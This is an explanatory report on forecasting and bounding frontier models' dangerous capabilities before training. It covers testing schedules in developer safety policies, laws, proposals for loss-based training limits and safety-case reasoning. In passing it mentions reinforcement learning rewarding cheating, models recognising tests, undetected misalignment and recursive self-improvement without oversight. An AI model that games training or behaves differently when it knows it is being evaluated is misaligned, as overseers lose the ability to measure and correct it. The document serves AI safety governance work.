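The choice of scale also matters for the developer's own test. Suppose A scores 5% and the model before it, with a tenth of the compute, scored 2%. Suppose also that on some scale, ability grows by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. The developer can't tell from these two scores which scale that is.

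| Scale on which the steps are equal | After one more tenfold increase | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 8% | 11% |
| Bell-curve units (standard deviations) | 11% | 20% |
| Log-odds | 12% | 26% |
| Logarithm of the score | 12.5% | 31% |

One step ahead, every scale keeps the model below 20%. Two steps ahead, the forecasts run from 11% to 31%.

Forecasting can still work without a true interval scale. A developer only needs a scale on which past growth was regular, and a backtest can help find one. This is difficult for tests of dangerous capabilities because their scores are often near zero, where several scales fit the few available results equally well.

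Comparing models avoids the problem because it requires only their order. Lewis accepts that a higher score is usually evidence of a better model, even if the size of the gap means little. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments in which a developer can infer that a new model is acceptable if it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe to release. Model B should score higher than A, so its developer would need a reference model stronger than B that someone has already shown to be safe, and there may be no such model if B is at the frontier.

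## When do policies and laws require testing as training grows, and what has been proposed?

A well-designed test gives no protection if the developer runs it after the dangerous ability has appeared. Developers set the timing of tests mostly in their own safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these policies cover how and when a developer will test for dangerous abilities, and how the results will affect its development and release decisions. The earliest policies tied testing to the growth of training compute. Newer ones tie it more to the calendar or to releases. In late 2026, several leading industry figures proposed other triggers.

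### The first testing intervals

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, committed the company to test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without more pretraining.

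OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which appeared as a draft that December, set a shorter interval, with a test whenever effective compute had more than doubled. OpenAI planned to test before, during and after training, often enough to catch any significant change in ability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for a longer interval, with a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

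Anthropic and Google DeepMind both expected models to improve between tests and planned to set their alarm levels low enough to allow for it. Anthropic aimed for a safety margin that would cover a sixfold increase in effective compute, larger than its fourfold testing interval, so that training could continue while the tests ran. Google DeepMind designed its "early warning evaluations" to flag any model that might reach a threshold before the next round. Both plans assume that developers know how much ability a given increase in compute can add, and Barnett and Thiergart want developers to defend that assumption.

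The table applies the three intervals to model B's 100-day run. It starts from model A's score of 5% and uses the earlier forecast that B will finish at 12%. The last column shows how many times steeper than forecast the log-odds trend would have to be for B to pass 20% before the next test.

| Interval | Developer | Tests during B's run | Expected score one interval after A | Steepness needed to pass 20% |
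|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | OpenAI | Days 20, 40 and 80 | 6.5% | 5.4 times |
| 4-fold | Anthropic | Day 40 | 8.5% | 2.7 times |
| 6-fold | Google DeepMind | Day 60 | 10% | 2.1 times |

Large capability gains can go unnoticed between tests spaced a fourfold increase in compute apart. A trend 2.7 times steeper than forecast would be a large error, but forecasts of scores near zero have been off by more. Abilities that appear abruptly are a bigger problem, since even Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method predicted them at most a 4.3-fold increase in compute ahead. Anthropic's rule would also have required no further compute-triggered test after day 40, because the next one was due at 16 times A's compute and B stops at ten times.

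The dates in the table assume B's recipe is no more efficient than A's. If methods improved at Patel and Han's rate of 1.9-fold a year, B would reach four times A's effective compute on day 14 instead of day 40. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, sixfold a year, B would get there on day 2. A developer that underestimated its efficiency gains could therefore test weeks late while believing it had followed the policy.

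### Looser schedules and a late test

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the testing interval from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late under the old rule, which is harmless in itself but a rare case of a developer reporting that it missed its own deadline.

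Outsiders usually learn of such lapses only if the company discloses them. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a way for staff to report possible violations anonymously to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer.

In the new wording, Anthropic said it would "routinely" check whether six months had passed, or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, since its last comprehensive assessment, and would carry out another if either was true. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post, objected that "routinely" sets no date for the check and called the rule weaker than the original. A reply to the post, apparently from someone at the company, said the policy already promised a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

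The objection seems right about compute, even if the reply is right about the calendar. Suppose the developer checks every 60 days, and the checks fall on days 9 and 69 of B's run. B has used slightly less compute than A by the first check and almost seven times as much by the second. Nobody would notice that B had passed four times A's compute until a month after it happened.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also moved away from fixed multiples of compute. OpenAI's April 2025 revision linked testing mainly to new or updated deployments, but also required safeguards during development for models that reached its highest level, "Critical". Google DeepMind's 2025 revisions called for regular testing without giving a multiple.

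### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in February and reorganised the policy around two public documents. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic lists its goals for security, alignment and other safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and assesses the dangers of its models in a Risk Report due every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this structure.

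A reporting deadline, unlike a fourfold rise in compute, is a trigger that does not depend on how far a training run has progressed. If Anthropic published every six months, a 100-day run could start and finish between two reports. Publishing every three months would guarantee at least one report during the run, but it might come out on day 5 or day 95.

Anthropic may test more often than it reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and a review process before a model's internal deployment. Such a review can catch a dangerous model before staff start to use it, but the weights already exist by then. The report also lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, which was the main reason for testing during training.

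*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who worked with METR on the original idea, explains the change of course. One goal in 2023 was to make companies act urgently. If a company's policy said that it could not safely train a model with a certain ability until certain protections were in place, the company would have a strong reason to build those protections in time. Version 3.0 applies less pressure. GovAI quotes Anthropic as describing the roadmap goals as "no hard commitments", although missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

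Firm thresholds have also become harder to apply because the tests are becoming too easy for the models. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind justify releasing their models partly by upper bounds on the risk. It suggests that evaluators might turn to problems nobody has solved. A rule to stop at 20% works only while some test can still show that a model is below 20%. Developers are therefore probably more attracted to policies based on reports and arguments, although these are harder for outsiders to enforce.

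*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes another way to solve the timing problem, in which outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators could examine a model at any stage without waiting for a trigger. They could also check a company's monitoring and its response to warning signs, which no test of the model itself covers.

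### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10^25 operations, even if training hasn't started. Commission guidance from 2025 tells developers to estimate the total before they start a large pretraining run, which they can do because they have to reserve the chips in advance. In the running example, this applies to both A and B.

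Developers can meet the Act's safety duties by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. Signatories agree to run light tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points throughout a model's life, including its development. Each developer chooses its own trigger points, which can be based on time, training compute, stage of development or other criteria. Developers only have to finish the full risk assessment before the model goes on the market.

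The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. This is close to requiring a forecast of B's abilities. But the estimate can be a range of dates, and a developer can start training without showing that the model will stay below any level.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It would apply to B but not to A. Developers come under the law as soon as they start training such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, normally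 every three months. The law therefore applies to some models before release, but does not require testing before or during training.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the California law, and like that law it relies on published frameworks and incident reports instead of tests at set points in a training run. The 2023 US executive order went further in one respect by requiring developers to report on planned training runs as well as current ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

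The most recent federal step is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could honour such commitments without testing a model at any particular point in training. The Accord could still affect models during training through outside evaluators, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that it advocated steps similar to his company's use of embedded evaluators.

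### Pachocki's common limits

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as a measure that developers could compare and build into shared safety standards. He called for "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, in a central passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

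Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when loss on OpenAI's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 50%, measured as a geometric mean. Models may reach this range soon. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss has recently fallen by 0.156 a year, and at that rate a developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months.

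Unlike a capability bound, this limit would apply because nobody can say what lies beyond it. Pachocki says he does not know what the new abilities will be, and that developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse, and models to get better at recognising tests. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, made the related point that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

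Loss has a practical advantage as a trigger because a developer can forecast it before training. A forecast error of 1% seems realistic for a tenfold scale-up with an unchanged recipe. At a loss near 0.7, that is an error of 0.007, or about a third of the width of Pachocki's window. The developer can also check the loss every day during the run with almost no extra effort. But the rule would have to state whether it applies to the loss before or after the learning rate has decayed. If decay lowered the loss by 2.45%, as it did in the diffusion language models, a checkpoint with a loss of 0.71 before decay would have a loss of about 0.69 after it.

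Some people welcomed the proposal. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling it the company's most important publication in some time, and METR's Ajeya Cotra calling loss a natural measure for setting limits. Another commenter preferred it to compute alone because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Loss per token is harder to compare between companies because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models are equally good at predicting text, with a loss of 0.175 per character. If the first company's tokens average four characters and the second's average three, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.525. A rule that stops training when loss falls below 0.60 per token would stop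 the second company but not the first. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this difference.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and giving arguments for and against using loss as a limit. He wants to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that a limit based on it has drawbacks that other measures would have to make up for.

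The most basic problem is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned a limit on pretraining would also encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which poses its own alignment problems. For example, it can reward cheating. A cap intended to give safety work more time could move effort into a riskier kind of training. Developers could also use that time to find better ways to train models.

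Ivanov quantified the first problem. He estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress if the trend in open models also holds for closed ones, which he considers far from certain. The example here combines his estimates with the same invented link as before between index points and success on the test of dangerous tasks. An uncapped series of models starting at A's 5% would pass the 20% threshold after about 14 months. With loss frozen at A's level, it would take about 27 months. The cap would provide a valuable delay of about 13 months but would not prevent models from crossing the threshold.

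Kaplan's alternative is less settled than his objections. Don't Worry About the Vase had complained a few days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete metric. Kaplan's article plots loss alongside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is one possible metric. Because the index scores finished models, it reflects the effects of reinforcement learning. But developers can't measure it before training, and it has no natural unit for setting a limit.

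### Gaming and unused progress

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, assessed a simple version of Pachocki's idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). In this version, developers would train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. The group concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other proposals for slowing AI down.

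One worry is that developers could game a cap based on loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens in a test text. A company could build an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. A single Z in the test text would make this model's loss infinite, so it would pass any cap that treats high loss as a sign of low capability.

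An auditor would spot that trick at once, but a milder version could be enough. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.70, and its developer trains it to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million instead of 40%. Each of these tokens adds 12.9 to the total loss, so the measured average rises by 0.129, to 0.83. That would conceal most of a year's progress at OpenAI's recent rate.

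Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company has hidden. They add that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, because a company could have legitimate reasons to change how it splits text into tokens or to train its models on something other than predicting the next token. They think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set. They also note that Pachocki does not say who would judge compliance.

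Their other main worry is an overhang of improvements that companies have discovered but not yet used. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year under a one-year cap, a company could multiply its effective compute by six on the day the cap ended, without buying more chips. That exceeds the fourfold increase after which Anthropic once required a new test. The unused methods could also leak or be stolen, which would help companies that had not joined the agreement.

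Larsen and colleagues do not think an overhang defeats the proposal. They argue that it does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first, and that developers might lift the limits gradually or never. They also note that almost every other way of slowing AI development has a similar effect. They would be much more in favour if the agreement also restricted the build-up of unused methods. They are more pessimistic about post-training than Ivanov's figures suggest. They find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

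The same group has a rival plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), under which companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The companies would then shift chips from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year, but say that this would most likely be insufficient by itself. Because the plan limits an input, it avoids the problem of measuring a model's ability, but the developer of B would not learn from it whether B will be dangerous.

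### Amodei's principles and a delayed training run

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. A speed limit would guard against full recursive self-improvement. The fifth element, pacing the frontier, would include government power to block risky training, which could apply before a model's weights exist. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

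The speed limit is a waiting period between training a model and using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The frontier tests described earlier take from days to a couple of weeks, so 14 days leaves time for one round but little to act on a surprising result. The wait begins after training, so it does not address theft of the weights or an incident during the run.

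Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

This sequence puts security in place before the weights exist, which addresses METR's warning about undeployed models. The delay also put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, since Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Lotz, however, Anthropic delayed because of the state of its safeguards, not because of a forecast of what the model would be able to do. Anthropic made the decision alone, and it does not oblige other companies to do the same.

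Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports two of Amodei's conditions for a federal law: it should set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and complying with it should not protect companies from liability for harm. But Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and doubts that racing to build the best model is a good way to raise other companies' standards.

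### Compute, loss or measured ability?

The rules and proposals use three quantities to decide when a developer must test or stop.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Counts better pretraining methods? | Counts post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, almost exactly | No | Only the compute it uses |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, to about 1% if the recipe is unchanged | Yes | No |
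| Measured ability | No | Yes | Yes, if the tested model has had it |

Compute is the easiest measure to verify, but a fixed limit weakens every year as methods improve. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and if it had trained only those, California's law would not have covered any of them. Effective compute corrects for better methods, but estimates of the correction range from about twofold to tenfold a year, and the developer would make the estimate.

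Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit of 0.70 would still mark the same level of capability after a breakthrough in pretraining, because loss already reflects better data and architectures. But loss doesn't capture gains made after pretraining, such as the 22 index points between GPT-4o and o3.

Of the three, measured ability is closest to what people fear, and it is the only one on which the developer of B could set a 20% threshold. But a developer can't measure it until a model exists, and each result takes days or weeks. A score near the top of a test's range also doesn't give an upper limit on the model's ability.

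These weaknesses mostly don't overlap, so a developer could use each quantity for a different job. Compute is suited to scheduling tests, because the developer knows in advance when B's training compute will reach twice A's. Between tests, the developer can monitor B's loss, and should run the next full test early if the loss falls faster than forecast. The developer should decide whether to continue the run based on B's measured ability after realistic post-training.

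None of these measures gives the developer a bound on the model's capabilities before the run starts. The EU's Code calls for estimated dates, Pachocki's limits would stop a run without predicting the resulting model's capabilities, and Anthropic issues its reports on a calendar schedule. METR's template for smaller developers comes closest, because it requires a safety case before a scale-up.

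## Under what conditions can a bound set before training be trusted?

METR's template for smaller developers calls for a safety case before each scale-up. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes four arguments a developer can make about an AI model: it can't cause serious harm (inability), safeguards would stop it from doing so (control), it reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), or other AI systems have verified that it is safe (deference).

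A capability bound on model B is an inability argument about a model that nobody has trained yet. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers have so far relied mainly on inability arguments, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) is devoted to one about cyberattacks. Inability arguments are attractive because they hold whatever the model or its users intend to do.

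### From a finished model to a planned one

*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) breaks the inability argument for a finished model into six premises:

1. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, has worked out how users or the model itself could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed "proxy tasks", and a model that fails them could not carry out those plans.
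3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks require.
5. The model will keep failing as it learns, or as people modify it, while it is in use.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful plans to compete with users and AI systems.

Before training B, its developer can reuse the harmful plans and proxy tasks chosen for A. But it can't show that B fails them, and it can show that fine-tuning works on A but not on B. The developer already had to assume that a model will stay incapable while people modify it, and that assumption now has to cover ten times the compute, a new recipe and new post-training.

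The plans can also go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model that gains a qualitatively new ability, such as operating a computer, may need a separate assessment even if it does worse on ordinary benchmarks. A red team that worked with A may have missed a plan that becomes practical only with B.

Some evidence about finished models can't support a bound set before training. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies it, and supports the claim with tests in which the system refuses harmful requests. But refusal is a trained behavior that someone with the weights can train away.

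A developer can occasionally show that a model lacks a capability without testing it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* mentions GPT-2, an early text model whose architecture and training data show that it can't process audio. A developer could make this kind of argument before training, but nothing in a general language model's architecture would similarly prevent it from learning to hack. As models become more autonomous, it also gets harder to argue that a model can't do something because it lacks the tools, since it might obtain them itself.

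### What the developer has to show

The developer can replace the premise about staying incapable with six narrower ones, each of which it can support with evidence.

1. The scale-up is small. The developer should add up the effects of compute, better methods and post-training, and show that the total is well within the two orders of magnitude over which forecasts of test scores have been reliable.
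2. B will use the recipe that produced the forecast. The developer fixes the recipe, trains a new series of small models with it, and repeats the fit if anything changes.
3. Some measure moves before B reaches the threshold. This could be success on single steps, a low pass rate over thousands of attempts, or scores after fine-tuning. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests tracking loss on scientific or technical text, which changes continuously and is available before ordinary benchmarks become useful.
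4. The developer has tried hard to bring out A's abilities. It should give A the post-training and tools planned for B, and start the forecast from the top of A's confidence interval.
5. The margin is at least as large as the worst relevant error in past forecasts.
6. The developer has committed to test B during the run and to stop at a level it set in advance.

The commitment to test and stop shortens the time anyone has to rely on the forecast, but it doesn't improve the forecast itself. The commitment also has to name the test and the threshold, because developers revise both. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. After a revision, even a well-justified one, the developer needs a new bound.

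An argument that depends on six premises can be weak even if each premise is fairly safe. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is only 74%. For a 99% chance that all six are true, each would need to be about 99.8% likely. B might stay below the threshold even if a premise is false, so the risk that it crosses is lower than these numbers might suggest. But the developer can't claim 99% confidence in the bound if each premise is merely likely.

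### Turning past errors into a margin

To set a margin, the developer needs a record of backtests, each using only information that was available before training. The developer can express each error as an odds ratio, so that errors at low and high scores are comparable. The table shows an invented record.

| Scale-up | Forecast | Actual score | Actual odds divided by forecast odds |
|---|---|---|---|
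| 3-fold | 10% | 11% | 1.11 |
| 3-fold | 40% | 41% | 1.04 |
| 10-fold | 8% | 7% | 0.87 |
| 10-fold | 15% | 14% | 0.92 |
| 10-fold | 20% | 26% | 1.40 |
| 10-fold | 30% | 45% | 1.91 |

A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low, which is the dangerous direction of error. B's forecast is 12%, and its odds would have to be 1.83 times the forecast odds for it to reach 20%.

The largest underestimate at the planned distance is 1.91-fold, which would raise B's forecast to 21%. A developer that adjusts for this error would not start the run without stronger safeguards. Averaging all six errors and ignoring their direction gives a typical error of 1.25-fold, which would raise the forecast to only 15% and make the run look safe. But that average includes two easy threefold forecasts and two harmless overestimates.

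The same record supports a smaller scale-up. If the developer plans only a threefold increase from A, the forecast is 7.7%, and even the worst error recorded for a tenfold increase would raise it to only 14%.

Taking the largest past error is still less cautious than it sounds. If the next error comes from the same distribution as n earlier ones, the chance that it is larger than all of them is

1/(n + 1)

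With four tenfold backtests, that is 20%, and the developer would need 99 to get it down to 1%. It could try to do better by assuming that errors follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, but four errors leave the spread of the curve very uncertain. After allowing for that, the upper limit for B is 31% at 95% confidence and 52% at 99%. So four backtests are too few to give a bound that meets the usual standard of statistical confidence, even though none of the past errors was enormous.

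### Why the record is short and its errors related

If a tenfold scale-up takes 20 months, a developer completes six scale-ups in a decade and would need 165 years to complete 99. Companies release new models much more often, but many are not large scale-ups. Small models can provide more backtests, but using them requires assuming that errors at small scale resemble those at large scale.

Researchers outside the companies have few models they can use to test a bound. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no public model family besides Pythia that was suitable for their backtest. Other families, including Llama 3, have too few saved checkpoints, or their developers don't disclose how much training text each model received.

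Testing each generation on many benchmarks adds less information than it appears to. A change that makes a model better than expected at one task usually makes it better at others too. If n errors have an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. (The formula is exact for averages and only a guide for extremes.) Ruan and colleagues found that one common factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models' benchmark scores. If forecast errors are as closely related, with ρ = 0.8, ten benchmarks are worth 1.2 independent ones, and 40 errors from four generations are worth about five.

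Errors in different generations can also share causes. A team may use the same forecasting method each time, or several generations may come from a period when nobody did much reinforcement learning. A long run of accurate forecasts from that period would have helped little in forecasting the first reasoning models.

A change in trend can make the whole record too optimistic. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to produce the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

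In the running example, B passes 20% if the log-odds trend is 1.6 times as steep as forecast, and would score 24% if it is 1.9 times as steep. The comparison is loose because METR measured progress over time, not per unit of compute. Still, a company that based its margin on its errors before October 2025 could easily have set it too small.

Bot Mutiny also reports METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though METR calls this substantially uncertain. If the guess is roughly right, forecasting becomes harder with every generation, because each new model may change how fast the next one improves. Forecasting errors from when people did nearly all the research would then be a poor guide to future errors.

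### The distance from A to B

The tenfold increase in compute is only part of the distance from A to B. Suppose that better methods make each operation 2.5 times as effective, and that the planned post-training is worth another fivefold increase in compute. These factors are illustrative. The total is

10 × 2.5 × 5 = 125

or about 2.1 orders of magnitude, just outside the range in which the Pythia backtests were reliable. The developer can shorten this distance by testing a version that already has some of the improvements.

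| Version tested | Remaining compute | Better methods | Post-training | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A as released | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 125 |
| A with B's post-training | 10 | 2.5 | – | 25 |
| B at half its compute, without the planned post-training | 2 | – | 5 | 10 |
| B at half its compute, with the planned post-training | 2 | – | – | 2 |

Testing A with the planned post-training removes a factor of 5 before the run begins. Testing B's halfway checkpoint removes far more, but by then B's weights already exist.

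The earlier forecast of 12% included only the tenfold increase in compute. If each tenfold increase in total distance multiplies the odds by 2.6, as in that forecast, a 125-fold increase raises A's 5% to 28%. The developer would then expect B to pass the threshold, and no margin could justify the bound. Even without extra compute, better methods and post-training would produce a model that scores 13%, and an error as large as the worst in the invented record would raise that to 22%.

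The halfway checkpoint would also come too late. If the developer gives each checkpoint the planned post-training, the day 20 checkpoint of the 100-day run should score about 17%, and B should reach the 20% threshold around day 35. A ten-day test of the day 20 checkpoint would finish on day 30, leaving five days to act. The day 50 checkpoint should score about 23%. Its result would make the forecast for the rest of the run much more precise, but it would arrive on day 60, about 25 days after B passed the threshold.

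These conversions are all rough, because methods and post-training don't affect every skill the way compute does, and the factors may depend on each other. For example, reinforcement learning may work better on a larger model. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, they would contribute a factor of 20 over 20 months instead of 2.5, and the total factor would be 1,000.

The factor for post-training is even less certain. Ivanov's trend in open models gives a gain of 11.5 index points over 20 months at a fixed loss. Under the invented link between index points and success on the dangerous tasks, that gain is equivalent to about a 16-fold increase in compute, and the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would be equivalent to about a 200-fold increase. A developer that uses a factor of 5 is therefore assuming fairly little progress in post-training, and should measure the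 gain on A instead.

### When safety depends on limited ability

In a 2025 report, Anthropic made a safety case that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to METR (2025), which reviewed the report, Anthropic also argued that this assessment applied to future models within a specified scope. Specifying a scope makes sense because anyone can then ask whether a new model is still covered.

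Since then, even finished models have become difficult to bound. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Opus 4.6 did too well on the existing tests for them to set an upper limit on its capabilities, so Anthropic based its finding about those capabilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

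METR (2026) had the same difficulty in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound and couldn't get one. It judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model's results were consistent with it being roughly on trend. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily from past trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself.

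In both cases, METR had access to the model and still needed the trend to help judge its limits. A forecast for the next model would start from that judgment, so any error in it would carry over.

METR's October review shows how much a safety claim can depend on a model's limited capabilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (goals or behaviour that their developer did not intend). Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would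 detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

If the next model is so capable that its limits no longer provide much reassurance, Anthropic would have to rely on the parts of its argument that METR found less convincing. One of those is a fallback in case a model has serious, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic considers that very unlikely, but claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it happens. The overall risk could therefore rise sharply with capability even if the safeguards and the chance of misalignment stayed the same.

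*Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that once a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold, its developer has to show that nobody will use the capability to cause unacceptable harm. That argument needs security, monitoring and alignment evidence, which can take months to build. The developer therefore needs to know before the training run whether the model will still lack the capability at the end of it. If a bound fails unexpectedly, the developer has too little time to build the new argument.

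It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had access to extensive private data and was writing nearly four months after the date in question. A forecaster working before training has less evidence and is unlikely to be more certain.

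### The case for trusting short steps

A bound only has to hold until the next test result arrives, not for the entire run. Starting from A's 5%, doubling the total distance should multiply the odds by 1.33. Reaching the threshold would take a 4.75-fold rise, so the bound fails only if the forecast is too low by a factor of 3.6. That is almost twice the worst error on a tenfold extrapolation in the invented record.

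It is also larger than the best-known recent surprise, Claude Mythos Preview's score of 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend. Under the invented link between index points and test scores, a surprise of that size raises the odds 1.8-fold. A developer starting at 5% could absorb one over each doubling.

Errors don't accumulate over a series of short steps, because the developer starts each forecast from a new test result. If a forecast fails, the model can be beyond the threshold without the developer knowing only until the next result arrives. The developer also doesn't need to know the true scaling formula, because the plausible curves barely differ over one doubling.

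A developer with a short record of forecasts can still make a reasonable case for its bound if the distance to the threshold is several times larger than any forecasting error it has seen. This also requires that the test can detect progress and that the checkpoints have had the planned post-training.

### Why bounds can fail near the threshold

The room for error shrinks as models improve. At a score of 15%, the odds have to rise only 1.42-fold to reach a score of 20%, and an ordinary doubling raises them 1.33-fold. The bound then fails if the forecast odds are too low by just 6%. No published method forecasts test scores that accurately. Inability arguments are therefore strongest for models that few people would have worried about, and they weaken as the developer gets closer to a decision that depends on them.

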